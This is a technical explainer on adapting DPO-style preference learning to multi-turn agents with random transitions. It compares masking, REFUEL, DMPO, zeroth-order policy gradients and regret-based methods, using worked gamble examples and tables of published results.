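The test has to redraw whatever is hidden from the policy, covering different hidden states that fit what the policy has observed so far. For example, a fifth of customers might want an exchange and the rest a refund, while their first messages look the same. Offering an exchange straight away is then a gamble. But if the simulator fixes each customer's wish in advance, replaying a single case always gives the same result, so the process looks deterministic.

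Next states can differ without differing in value, as when only a timestamp changes, so we need to measure how much their values vary. To estimate this variance, v_h, at one step, we can repeat the action to collect several possible next states, run the reference policy to the end several times from each, and average the rewards for each state. If these averages differ by more than the variation among the continuations would explain, the excess variance estimates v_h. The identity uses values under the optimal policy, which we don't know yet, so this estimate is only a stand-in.

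The next step is to compare the bound with the reward differences that decide the votes. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and there are five random steps. If the luck at each step has a standard deviation of 0.02, the bound is 4 × √(5 × 0.0004) = 0.18, well below the difference between success and failure. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the bound is 2.7, which is more than any possible difference in reward, so it rules nothing out. In that case, the auditor needs to check whether the options carry different risks and look for rare extreme results. A few dozen replays can easily miss a disaster that happens once in a thousand runs, so the auditor also needs to know how the process can fail.

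Replays take extra compute. Li and colleagues' training method branches off at up to four points in each trajectory and runs an alternative from each point to the end. It took 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of main trajectories. An audit can replay from a small sample of states instead.

### The multi-turn loss

Maths problems with a code interpreter usually pass this audit. Xiong and colleagues therefore use the multi-step loss for them, which for one pair of trajectories is

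−log σ( β · Σ_h log( π_θ(a_h^w | s_h^w) / π_ref(a_h^w | s_h^w) ) − β · Σ_h log( π_θ(a_h^l | s_h^l) / π_ref(a_h^l | s_h^l) ) ),

where w marks the winning trajectory and l the losing one. Their paper prints the two sums in the opposite order, which would train the model to prefer the losing trajectory. The gradient they give later has the right order, as does the similar loss for whole agent trajectories in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). To check an implementation, raise the winner's log-probability slightly and confirm that the loss falls.

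The sums cover only the model's own actions. Tool output is part of the state, so the model reads it, but the loss has no term for predicting it. This exclusion, called *masking*, is justified because the environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio. If the sums included tool output, the program would use the language model's probabilities for it instead of the environment's, and the model's probabilities change during training. The loss could then fall because the model got better at predicting what the interpreter printed in winning trajectories, even if its decisions had not improved.

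In the experiments, a model could take up to six turns per problem. Xiong and colleagues sampled 30 trajectories for each problem and paired one that reached the correct answer with one that didn't. They repeated sampling and training for three rounds. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and then on MATH (harder problems).

| Model | Before DPO | DPO without masking | DPO with masking |
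|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1, 7B | 77.5% / 46.1% | 81.7% / 48.9% | 83.9% / 51.2% |
| CodeGemma-1.1, 7B | 77.3% / 46.4% | 79.1% / 48.9% | 81.5% / 50.1% |
| Mistral-v0.3, 7B | 77.8% / 42.7% | 79.8% / 45.1% | 82.3% / 47.5% |
| Gemma-2, 9B | 84.1% / 51.0% | 85.2% / 53.1% | 86.3% / 54.5% |

In every comparison, models trained with masking scored a further 1.1 to 2.5 points higher. Faulty programs sometimes produced long, strange output, and Xiong and colleagues think learning to predict it harmed the models' reasoning. The choice of reference policy made a larger difference. The 83.9% and 51.2% for Gemma-1.1 came from replacing the reference policy with the latest model after each round. With the original reference policy throughout, masked training reached only 79.9% and 48.0%.

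These results show that the loss is useful when transitions are predictable. They don't test whether the loss can recover a reward from noisy votes, because an answer check picked every winner.

Advice on masking varies more for the imitation stage that often comes before DPO or reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats masking as a fixed rule there too. A model that learns to predict tool output may invent a search result instead of running the search, and this problem doesn't show up in the training loss. But Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, found that predicting terminal output during imitation can help later reinforcement learning. Their 4-billion-parameter model then solved 7.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks on a single attempt, compared with 5.6% for a model trained on actions alone. With 8 billion parameters, the model trained to predict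 output did worse on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better with 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). These results don't justify unmasking observations in the DPO loss, because its derivation doesn't include predicting them.

Masking stops the loss from counting the environment's words as the model's own, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck, because the rater has still seen what those words led to. The masked loss is therefore still limited to deterministic transitions, and *Sign-SZPO* (2025) describes DPO and its online version as designed only for that case.

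### Agent training with random environments

Developers have used DPO for agents whose environments would fail the audit. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained a planner that chooses among tools including live Google and web searches. They write each tool result as a random draw, yet apply the reward-policy formula to whole trajectories, as if the policy could set the probability of each one. In the gamble example, that formula gives an "optimal" policy whose gambles pay off 99.9% of the time, which no choice of actions can achieve. The tool probabilities cancel in the loss, leaving the masked loss without the luck terms. Truong and colleagues run the language models among their tools at temperature 0 to make them deterministic, but this doesn't make the search results deterministic.

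The paper compares DPO on whole trajectories with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and with its own version of DPO, which adds comparisons between similar steps and gives more weight to difficult pairs.

| Method | Bamboogle (search) | 2Wiki (search) | GAIA (general agent tasks) | AIME 2024 (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.4% | 60.0% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
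| Flow-GRPO | 69.6% | 77.2% | 33.1% | 40.0% |
| Full method | 81.6% | 81.5% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

DPO trails reinforcement learning by about as much on maths problems, where search should matter little, as on two of the other tests, which is evidence against luck as the cause. Truong and colleagues suggest instead that DPO does worse because a single verdict on a whole trajectory doesn't identify which steps were good. The step comparisons in the full method also take their labels from the final result, so they don't remove luck either, but the method still did best.

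Votes based on success or failure may explain part of this. Suppose a task depends on one choice, and tool A leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and tool B 50%. A succeeds and B fails with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the reverse happens with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so A wins 60% of the pairs in which only one tool succeeds. DPO ranks the tools correctly, although it infers a reward difference of 0.41 when the success rates differ by only 0.1. With a single decision and only two possible results, luck distorts the size of the preference but not its direction. Luck can also reverse the direction when rewards are graded or when the success check fails to record disasters.

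Some developers choose pairs in ways that limit the influence of luck. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, used tau2-bench, a customer-service test with a simulated user whose goal the agent can't see. Tang found the point where a successful and a failed conversation diverged and compared only the two actions there. Tang also used the benchmark's labels of correct actions to screen out doubtful pairs, such as those whose rejected action was correct. This makes it less likely that an action is preferred only because the user happened to cooperate later. Training on the 161 remaining pairs raised the average reward over 375 tasks from 0.338 to 0.355. In airlines and retail, which accounted for most of the gain, 40 tasks improved and 25 got worse, so the effect is modest.

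By contrast, *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) compares each action in a higher-reward episode with the action at the same step of a lower-reward one. If one episode did better by luck, all its actions are still labeled as preferred. The two actions may also come from different states, and then the values of those states don't cancel in the loss.

*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) labels preference pairs without using the final result. It removes unnecessary steps from a recorded trajectory, then treats the edited version as the winner and the original as the loser. Both reach the same final answer, so luck can't determine which one is preferred. In one set of experiments, five kinds of edit produced agents that were much cheaper to run, while a sixth made training diverge. But pairs like these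 can teach an agent only how to reach an answer more efficiently, not which of two risky actions is more likely to succeed.

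## Choosing a method when transitions are random

DPO gets the gamble wrong because it averages votes. The gamble is worth 0.6 more than the safe action on average, but it wins only 41.5% of the votes, which corresponds to a difference of −0.34 under the logistic function. To get 0.6, a method has to average over outcomes on the reward scale. Several methods do this, with very different requirements, but at least one method designed for multi-turn tasks does not.

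### A reward model followed by reinforcement learning

The two-stage method, which trains a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning, is still the obvious fallback because reinforcement learning averages rewards instead of votes. The reward model's input must include the transitions that occurred. Developers also need votes that follow a known link function, an environment they can run many times, and memory for the extra networks.

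Even with the right inputs, fitting the reward first can fail if the policy has to explore. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which a poorly fitted reward model keeps leading the policy to trajectories that provide no new information. In the worst case, no number of trajectories is enough.

If running the environment takes a lot of time or money, developers can learn its transition rule too. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, PSPL, that keeps one probability distribution over possible rewards and another over possible transition rules, both initialized from stored data. In each round, PSPL draws two guesses, each consisting of a reward and a transition rule, and works out the best policy for each guess. It runs both policies once, asks a rater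 to compare the two trajectories and updates the distributions. Because the planning step averages over possible next states, lucky transitions don't distort the choice of policy.

For S states, A actions, H steps and K rounds, the expected shortfall of PSPL's final policy provably shrinks roughly as √(S²AH³/K), and faster with a large starting dataset from a competent rater. The guarantee requires finite sets of states and actions and a reward linear in known features, so it doesn't cover a conversation. In tests on RiverSwim, where a swimmer fights a random current, and on MountainCar, PSPL had lower regret than two other preference-based methods. It also beat DPO, but PSPL collected new comparisons while DPO had only the stored data, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from random transitions and how much from fresh data.

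### Subtracting luck with a value function

The identity for random transitions suggests a more direct repair. A vote depends on the difference in skill plus the difference in luck, so if we knew the luck we could add it inside DPO's loss as a *margin*, a fixed amount that shifts the prediction for each pair:

−log σ( β · Σ_h log-ratio_h^w − β · Σ_h log-ratio_h^l + L^w − L^l )

Here L^w and L^l are the total luck of the winning and losing trajectories. For the gamble, the margin is 6.4 when it succeeds and −1.6 when it fails. Adding a skill difference of 0.6 gives predicted vote shares of σ(7) and σ(−1), which exactly match the raters' shares, so the loss is lowest at the right answer.

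The difficulty is knowing the luck. To calculate it, we need a value function V and a second function that predicts the next state's value from the current state and action. Both depend on the reward, which nobody observes. The margin also has to be about the right size:

| Size of the margin, relative to the true luck | Difference inferred (true value 0.6) |
|---|---|
| No margin (DPO) | −0.34 |
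| 50% | −0.14 |
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 150% | 1.40 |

With this gamble, the values must be at least about 61% of their true size for the loss to rank the two actions correctly. A value function that understates differences too much, as a heavily regularised network may do, would lead the policy to favour the worse action.

Chen and colleagues show one sound way to learn the reward and value functions. With deterministic transitions, a trajectory's total reward equals the sum of Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_{h+1}) over its steps, so a single value function is enough to fit the feedback. With random transitions, that sum equals the total reward minus the luck in the transitions. Chen and colleagues therefore fit a reward function to the feedback, together with a value function that must satisfy the Bellman equation under that reward. They also add a bonus for high estimated value at the start to encourage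 exploration.

In the gamble, even the true values have an average squared error of 10.24 when we check the Bellman equation on samples. Each sample shows only one of the two possible next states, and 10.24 is the variance due to chance. Training could wrongly lower this error by giving the two next states more similar values. To correct for this, the method subtracts the smallest squared error that any function in a comparison class achieves on the same samples, so the true values score about zero.

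The theorem covers votes that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the function classes, the method gets within ε of the best expected reward after a number of trajectories proportional to C · H³/ε², where C measures how varied the reachable states and actions are. The function classes must contain the true reward and value, and the comparison class must contain whatever the Bellman equation produces from functions in those classes. The method solves a maximisation with a minimisation inside it, which Chen and colleagues describe as computationally inefficient. It has no KL penalty and picks the action with the highest value, so it is a source of ideas for a margin rather than a version of DPO.

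They also prove that in some two-step problems with known transitions, the number of trajectories needed to learn from total rewards alone grows exponentially with the number of reward features d, while learning from a reward at each step takes about d²/ε² trajectories. Preferences between whole trajectories carry less information than total rewards, so no choice of loss can avoid this exponential growth.

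### Comparing actions from the same state

Luck in the transitions also has no effect if raters compare two actions in the same state and vote according to the difference in Q. Q already averages over next states, so DPO's original derivation applies to each state without change.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* for a uniform reference policy, where the KL penalty becomes a bonus for randomness. Suppose the probability that a rater prefers one action to another is a logistic function of the difference in their optimal soft Q-values, and all pairs of actions are equally common. Then the optimal policy is the only one that minimises the loss. The proof holds even when transitions are random, but it depends on votes following Q, and real raters may not judge this way.

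Their method, Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA), can also generate votes when numerical rewards are available. It trains a network to estimate Q, then compares the action recorded at one stored state with the action recorded at the most similar stored state. The action with the higher estimated Q wins. These votes contain no noise, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The loss keeps falling as the winner's probability approaches 1, however small its advantage. In six simulated control tasks, DFA still matched or beat soft actor-critic, a standard method that uses the rewards directly. A project with only votes would need a reward model to do the same.

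Another option is to show raters several outcomes at once. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) starts at the last decision and works backwards. At each state, it tries each of two actions M times, following the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. A rater then picks the batch with the higher average reward. Once every state has an action that has clearly beaten all the others, the algorithm moves back a step.

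They use batches because the better action can lose most single comparisons, as it does in their example, a gamble much like ours. In our example, if the rater always picks the higher average, a single gamble beats the safe action 20% of the time. A batch of four wins 59% of the time, because one success in four is enough to lift its average above the safe action's. If the rater's votes instead follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the averages, even a batch of two wins 51.7% of the time.

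The algorithm finds the exact optimal policy with any chosen probability below 1. The number of trajectories it needs grows with S, with the cube of A and of H, and with the inverse square of how far the best action's win rate exceeds one half. The last factor matters most, because that excess can be near zero or negative when batches are too small. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging moderate-sized batches needn't be much harder than judging single trajectories. That seems reasonable for their example of short drone flights, but less so for comparing four long conversations with four others.

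### Regression on relative future reward

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, designed a method called REFUEL for conversations, and they treat the user's reply as a random transition. One round has these steps:

1. Run the current policy π_t in conversation up to a randomly chosen turn, and call the conversation so far s.
2. Sample two responses from s, y and y′, and continue each conversation to the end with the current policy.
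3. Score both complete conversations with a reward model, giving R and R′.
4. Fit the next policy π by least squares, lowering

( β · [ log( π(y | s) / π_t(y | s) ) − log( π(y′ | s) / π_t(y′ | s) ) ] − (R − R′) )²

The difference R − R′ depends on chance in both continuations, but its average is the difference in Q under the current policy. Least squares fits averages, so this randomness adds noise to the fit but no bias. When we compare the gamble with the safe action, R − R′ is 7 a fifth of the time and −1 otherwise, so the least-squares prediction is the average, 0.6. With β = 1 and a uniform starting policy, this gives the correct probability of gambling under the next policy, 0.646.

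The standard deviation of R − R′ in this example is 3.2, so estimating its average with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 pairs.

REFUEL penalises distance from the previous policy, not from a fixed reference policy, so a second round on the gamble would raise the probability from 0.646 to 0.769, and ten rounds would take it above 0.99. Keeping the policy near its starting point requires stopping early or adding a penalty for distance from that point.

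The guarantee has a similar character. After T rounds, at least one of the policies falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount of order

H · √(1/T) + H · √(C_s · C_y · ε),

where ε is the average squared error of the regression. C_s and C_y are the largest ratios between how often the comparison policy and the trained policies visit a state or choose a response. If the trained policies never visit the states where a better policy would spend its time, C_s is infinite and the theorem promises nothing about that policy.

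The experiments started from Llama-3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user, and a separate model supplied the rewards. GPT-4 compared the resulting conversations with those of the starting model on 500 test prompts. REBEL is an earlier method with the same squared loss. Here it was trained like REFUEL, except that the conversation up to the chosen turn came from a stored dataset. The DPO run in the second row of the table used the same kind of data as REBEL but recorded only which conversation scored higher.

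| Method | Win rate, turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn only, stored responses | 51.2% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| DPO, all turns, stored histories | 57.4% | 51.6% | 49.2% | 52.7% |
| REBEL, all turns, stored histories | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL, two rounds | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 70.4% | 61.0% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

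The most relevant comparison is between DPO and REBEL, which uses regression, with both trained on stored histories. REBEL's win rate is 1.5 points higher, but with 500 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so this is weak evidence that random transitions hurt DPO. REFUEL's further gain of 2.4 points comes from training on its own conversations.

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues took the user's questions from existing dialogues, so both branches of a pair had the same questions and a lucky question couldn't favour either. REFUEL still won 79.6% of comparisons on one dataset, against 73.4% for the best alternative. REFUEL seems to be a good way to train for long conversations, but most of its measured advantage probably has little to do with correcting for luck.

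REFUEL's main practical requirement is the ability to return to an earlier state. With a simulated user, a program can do this by feeding in the same partial conversation again. But a real customer who has read one reply can't respond to a different one as if they had never seen the first, and a live website may have changed in the meantime. REFUEL also takes the reward model as given, so any error in that model carries over to the trained policy.

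### Why DMPO doesn't remove the problem

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, take a different route. They trace DPO's difficulty with several turns to the normalising term Z(s), which depends on the state and so fails to cancel. Their loss, DMPO, replaces the quantity that the KL penalty measures. In place of the policy's action probabilities, it uses the *occupancy measure* d(s, a), the share of its steps, discounted over time, that a policy spends taking action a in state s. If we could choose these shares freely, the optimum would be

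d*(s, a) = d_ref(s, a) · exp( r(s, a)/β ) / Z.

This Z is a single number for the whole problem. Votes compare trajectories of different lengths, which would leave different multiples of log Z on the two sides, so Shi and colleagues also assume that votes follow the average reward per step. Then Z cancels. The transition probabilities cancel too, as they do in the masked loss, and what remains is DPO's loss with a weight on each step:

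φ(t, T) = γ^t · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

Here t counts steps from 0, T is the trajectory's length and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Earlier steps get more weight. With ten steps and γ close to 1, the weights fall steadily from 1 to 0.1.

A policy can't freely set how often each state and action occurs, because it chooses only the actions and the environment determines which states follow. In the gamble with β = 1 and no discounting, every run spends half its steps on the choice and half on collecting the payoff. But the formula for d* puts 99.1% of all steps on collecting the payoff of 8 and only 0.3% on making the choice, which no policy can achieve. Even with deterministic transitions, half the steps would have to be choices, so the formula can fail there too.

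In DMPO's loss, the first step always has a weight of 1, and the second step of the gamble has only one possible action, so its log-ratio is zero. The loss is therefore identical to DPO's and produces the same policy. DMPO's derivation justifies the loss differently but does not remove the luck term.

Shi and colleagues concede that the optimum may be unattainable because each new state contains the previous one. They add that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in dynamic multi-turn environments in general, and call DMPO a good approximation. Their claim about all losses is too strong if it includes methods that learn a value function, since the theorem from Chen and colleagues covers random transitions.

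DMPO may still be useful as a way of weighting steps. If transitions are deterministic and all trajectories have the same length, each step's weight depends only on its position, and the usual cancellation works with a β that varies by position. The loss is then exact for an objective that penalises early departures from the reference policy more heavily. Shi and colleagues report better results than their baselines in simulations of a shopping site, science experiments and household tasks. These results can justify trying the weights, but they don't show that the loss accounts for random transitions.

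### Estimating the policy gradient from votes

Zhang and Ying avoid both the reward model and the reward-policy formula. They ask a local question: if we change the policy slightly, does its expected reward go up or down? Their algorithm is called *zeroth-order policy gradient* (ZPG), because it estimates a slope from comparisons of function values and never differentiates the reward. For a policy with d parameters θ, each iteration goes as follows:

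1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 in the space of parameters, and make a perturbed policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small distance.
2. Run the current and perturbed policies N times each, giving N pairs of trajectories.
3. Ask M raters about every pair, and record the share p_n who prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory. Trim shares that are too close to 0 or 1.
4. Turn each share into a reward difference with the inverse of the link function. For Bradley-Terry votes, this is log( p_n / (1 − p_n) ).
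5. Average the N differences. The result estimates how much more expected reward the perturbed policy earns.
6. Move θ along v by a step proportional to (d/μ) times that average.

The factor d is there because a random direction captures, on average, only a fraction 1/d of the gradient.

This works with random transitions because step 4 inverts each preference share before step 5 averages the results. Averaging the shares first would repeat DPO's mistake. Suppose the current policy always plays safe and the perturbed one always gambles, with a 20% chance of success. (A real perturbation would be much smaller.) When the gamble succeeds, 99.9% of raters prefer it, and inverting that share gives 7. When it fails, 26.9% prefer it, and inverting gives −1. The average is 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.

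Inverting each pair's vote share separately requires many votes per pair. With one vote, the share is 0 or 1, so its inverse is infinite unless we trim the share. The table shows the average estimate for the gamble when we trim shares to between 0.001 and 0.999, as Zhang and Ying did.

| Votes per pair | Average estimate (true value 0.6) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.17 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 |
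| Unlimited | 0.58 |

Collecting more pairs can't fix the error in the first row, because with one vote per pair the estimate depends only on the overall share of votes, which loses the information about luck. The small error that remains with unlimited votes comes from trimming, which caps each reward difference at 6.9. In their theory, Zhang and Ying set the trim from the largest possible reward, so it never cuts off a true share.

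The method needs fewer assumptions than DPO in some respects. Transitions can be random, the number of states can be infinite, and the reward can be any bounded function of the whole trajectory. The link function can be any increasing function that is smooth enough to invert, but the developer must know it. The expected reward must also vary smoothly with θ.

As tested, ZPG maximises only reward. Developers can add a KL penalty without extra work from raters. They can use log-probabilities on the sampled trajectories to estimate each policy's KL divergence, then subtract β times the difference in step 5.

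A variant, ZBCPG, perturbs only a random subset of the parameters at each iteration, which saves memory and lets several machines work in parallel. It has the same guarantee. For trajectories of H steps and T iterations, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most of order

H·d/T + d²·√(log M)/√M + H·d·√d/√N.

The first term shrinks with more iterations, the second with more votes per pair and the third with more pairs. The perturbation can't be too small, because the error from a finite panel is multiplied by d/μ.

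To bring the squared gradient down to ε, the total number of votes T·M·N must be of order d⁸H³/ε⁵, up to logarithms. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this by 256. For a policy with 100 parameters, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10^25 votes, ignoring constants. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the bound does not show that the method is feasible for a billion-parameter model.

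The guarantee also covers only reaching a *stationary point*, where the gradient is nearly zero. Such a point may be the best policy, a local optimum or a flat region. In the gamble, if one parameter sets the log-odds of gambling and p is the probability of gambling, the slope of expected reward is 0.6 · p · (1 − p). A policy that gambles once in a thousand times has a slope of about 0.0006, so it counts as nearly stationary even though gambling more would increase expected reward. The bound also applies to an iteration picked at random, not specifically to the last one.

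Zhang and Ying accept this so that their method applies more generally. XPO, by contrast, comes close to the best objective value, but only when transitions are deterministic. The algorithm from Zhang, Wei and Ying finds the best policy under random transitions, but it requires finite sets of states and actions, and raters who judge batches without error.

### The GridWorld experiments

To test ZPG, Zhang and Ying simulated an agent on a 5 by 5 grid. Each cell had a 50% chance of having a reward. Rewards were drawn from a standard normal distribution, so they were often negative. The agent started in the centre and took 20 steps up, down, left or right, but each move was reversed with probability 0.4. The policy had one parameter for each of the four actions in each cell, 100 in total.

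ZPG ran for 1,000 iterations, each with 1,000 pairs and 1,000 simulated raters per pair, for a total of one billion votes. The table gives the return (total reward) of each final policy, with a margin of error of about 0.09.

| Votes | ZPG | ZBCPG | Reward model + PPO | Online DPO | "Offline" DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 1,000 raters | 1.94 | 1.91 | 1.80 | 1.71 | −4.13 |
| Weibull, 1,000 raters | 2.13 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.69 | −4.25 |
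| Weibull, 100 raters | 2.02 | 2.16 | 1.63 | 1.69 | −4.22 |

The Weibull link isn't symmetric, so a trajectory whose reward is 2 higher gets 84% of the votes in one order of presentation and 94% in the other. This imitates raters who find a better option easier to recognise when it comes first. ZPG and ZBCPG used the true link, while the other methods assumed Bradley-Terry votes. This gave the new methods knowledge that a real project might not have, but the wrong assumption lowered the other methods' returns only slightly, from 1.80 to 1.72 for PPO and from 1.71 to 1.69 for online DPO.

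The new methods did best in every row, but their lead over PPO is uncertain. The margins of error come from evaluating a policy repeatedly, so they don't include differences between training runs. ZBCPG's return rose from 1.90 with 1,000 raters to 2.16 with 100, a larger change than the gap of 0.14 between ZPG and PPO in the first row. Fewer raters should make ZBCPG worse, if anything, so the rise is probably due to chance. PPO also had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, which ZPG didn't, and PPO's reward model learned from half as many votes.

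The run with 100 raters is still encouraging, because the theory requires at least on the order of H², or 400. (One figure caption gives the panel size as 200.) Returns fluctuated more during training with the smaller panel, and Zhang and Ying suggest that a KL penalty would steady them. When they split the panel of 1,000 among parallel copies of ZBCPG, using more copies made training faster but led to a worse final policy, as we would expect when each pair gets fewer votes.

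We can learn little about random transitions from offline DPO's return of −4.13. Zhang and Ying give two possible reasons for it: the loss is valid only for deterministic transitions, and the penalty kept the policy near a poor reference policy. According to their appendix, "offline" DPO collected 1,000 new pairs before each update, just like the online version, so a fixed dataset can't explain the result. The only difference the appendix gives is that online DPO replaced the reference policy with the current policy. Since both versions faced the same wind and had fresh data, the gap of 5.84 between their returns must come from the fixed reference policy and its effect on training.

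A poor reference policy may not be the whole explanation, though. If it chose the four directions equally often, no policy's divergence from it could exceed 20 × log 4 = 27.7, so the penalty at β = 0.1 would be at most 2.8. ZPG's policy would then score at least 1.94 − 2.8 = −0.8 on the penalised objective, so the policy that maximises that objective couldn't have a return of −4.13. Either the reference policy was much less uniform, or training stopped far from the optimum. Zhang and Ying do mention that DPO's loss becomes flat and hard to optimise when the penalty is weak.

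Online DPO is a fairer test of the effect of luck here, and it trailed PPO by only 0.09 and ZPG by 0.23. A small gap is expected because the wind reverses every action with the same probability, so opposite moves carry the same amount of luck, and DPO tends to rank actions correctly when their luck is similar. Replacing the reference policy after each update then repeats a step that is too small but in the right direction. On the gamble, the same procedure would repeat a step in the wrong direction, lowering the probability of gambling from 0.5 to 0.415 after one round and to about 0.03 after ten. GridWorld is therefore a mild test, and a grid with a few rare, very large rewards behind risky moves would be more informative.

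Khorasani and colleagues later ran DFA on a grid with the same rules. DFA learned faster than a reward model with PPO, even when the reward model had twice the usual data, and came close to PPO with the true rewards. It also beat ZPG, but the official ZPG code wasn't available, so Khorasani and colleagues wrote their own version and couldn't tune it to do any better. This suggests that ZPG is hard to reproduce from its description, but doesn't show that it is worse.

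DFA's success on the grid doesn't come from removing luck either. The raters compared whole trajectories, and DFA's loss for such votes is the same as DPO's with a uniform reference policy, because every trajectory had 20 steps with four possible actions at each. Each label was also the majority vote of 500 raters, so it showed little more than which trajectory had the higher total reward. That fits the view that this grid suits DPO's loss.

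### Which method to try first

The evidence doesn't single out a best method, so the choice depends mainly on what a developer can collect.

| What is available | First method to try |
|---|---|
| Stored votes, and no way to run the environment | A reward model that sees outcomes, with a transition model learned from the same trajectories |
| An environment to run, but no way back to an earlier state | A reward model that sees outcomes, followed by PPO or similar |
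| A simulator that can return to earlier states | A reward model that sees outcomes, followed by REFUEL |
| Raters who can judge an action's average result, or a batch of results | Comparisons of actions from the same state |
| A small policy, a known link function and hundreds of votes per pair | ZPG or ZBCPG |

Zhang and Ying suggest using AI raters to make the last option affordable. A language model can vote a thousand times on one pair, but the inversion works only if the share of votes reflects the size of the reward difference. A model that always gives the same answer produces a share of 0 or 1 however large the difference is. Before relying on such votes, a developer should check them on pairs whose reward difference is known.

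## Asking whether raters judged outcomes or decisions

The methods for random transitions correct for luck because they assume that raters compare the reward each trajectory received. Raters may instead judge the decisions, for example by preferring a poker player who folded a weak hand to one who stayed in and happened to draw the right card. If they do, luck doesn't affect their votes, and the multi-turn version of DPO's loss can be correct even when transitions are random.

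### Reward collected or regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that votes follow *regret*, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. The regret of an action is V − Q, its advantage with the sign reversed. If votes follow regret with the logistic link, then

P(τ₁ beats τ₂) = σ( Σ A(τ₁) − Σ A(τ₂) ),

where each sum adds up the advantages of the actions in that trajectory. The usual account has total rewards in place of the advantages. The luck identity, extended to trajectories that may stop early, shows how the two totals differ:

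Σ r = Σ A + V(start) − V(end) + Σ L

The two accounts predict the same votes if both trajectories start in the same state, both run until no reward can follow, and transitions are deterministic. The starting values then cancel, and the end values and luck terms are zero. Two complete responses to one prompt meet all three conditions, so a developer training a single-turn chatbot doesn't need to know which account is right.

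Judging outcomes and judging decisions can lead to different preferences between short clips, even when luck plays no part. In an example from the 2022 paper, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes the wall with a scrape. The first car has collected more reward, even though the second was driven better.

A third account lies between these two. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) calls it *change in expected return*, which is the reward collected plus the value of the final state minus the value of the starting state. By the identity, this equals Σ A + Σ L. A rater who judges this way looks ahead, and so counts the first car's coming crash against it, but still counts luck.

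In the gamble that pays 8 a fifth of the time, against a safe 1, the accounts predict these votes:

| What raters compare | Gamble's votes if it pays 8 | If it pays nothing | Overall | Difference DPO infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | 99.9% | 26.9% | 41.5% | −0.34 |
| Reward collected, in clips that stop just before the payoff | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Change in expected return | 99.9% | 26.9% | 41.5% | −0.34 |
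| Regret | 64.6% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 0.60 |

A rater who judges by regret compares the gamble's average reward of 1.6 with the alternative's reward of 1, regardless of the gamble's outcome. DPO then recovers the correct difference of 0.6, and at β = 1 the policy chooses the gamble with the optimal probability, 0.646.

Regret votes can also reveal the best action when raters never make mistakes. Suppose a risky action wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe action pays 0. The risky action is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Error-free votes on rewards rank winning first, the safe action second and losing last in both cases, so they can't show which action is better. Error-free votes on regret favour the safe action at 9 and the risky one at 11. The 2022 paper proves that unlimited regret votes identify the optimal actions under any link that gives the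 lower-regret clip more than half the votes. Knowing the optimal actions is not enough to determine a policy with a KL penalty, because its probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned the regret account into a training method, CPL. Their objective gives a bonus for randomness instead of penalising distance from a reference policy. The optimal policy then satisfies

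A(s, a) = β · log π*(a | s).

Votes depend on summed advantages, and each advantage is β times one log-probability, so we can write the vote probability in terms of the policy alone. The loss for a winning clip w and a losing clip l is

−log σ( β · Σ_t γ^t · log π_θ(a_t^w | s_t^w) − β · Σ_t γ^t · log π_θ(a_t^l | s_t^l) ),

where γ is a discount factor, which developers have to know or assume. Hejna and colleagues set it to 1 for CPL.

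DPO's derivation starts from rewards, so it needs the state values to cancel. CPL's starts from advantages and has no state values to cancel, so it allows random transitions, different starting states and clips that stop early.

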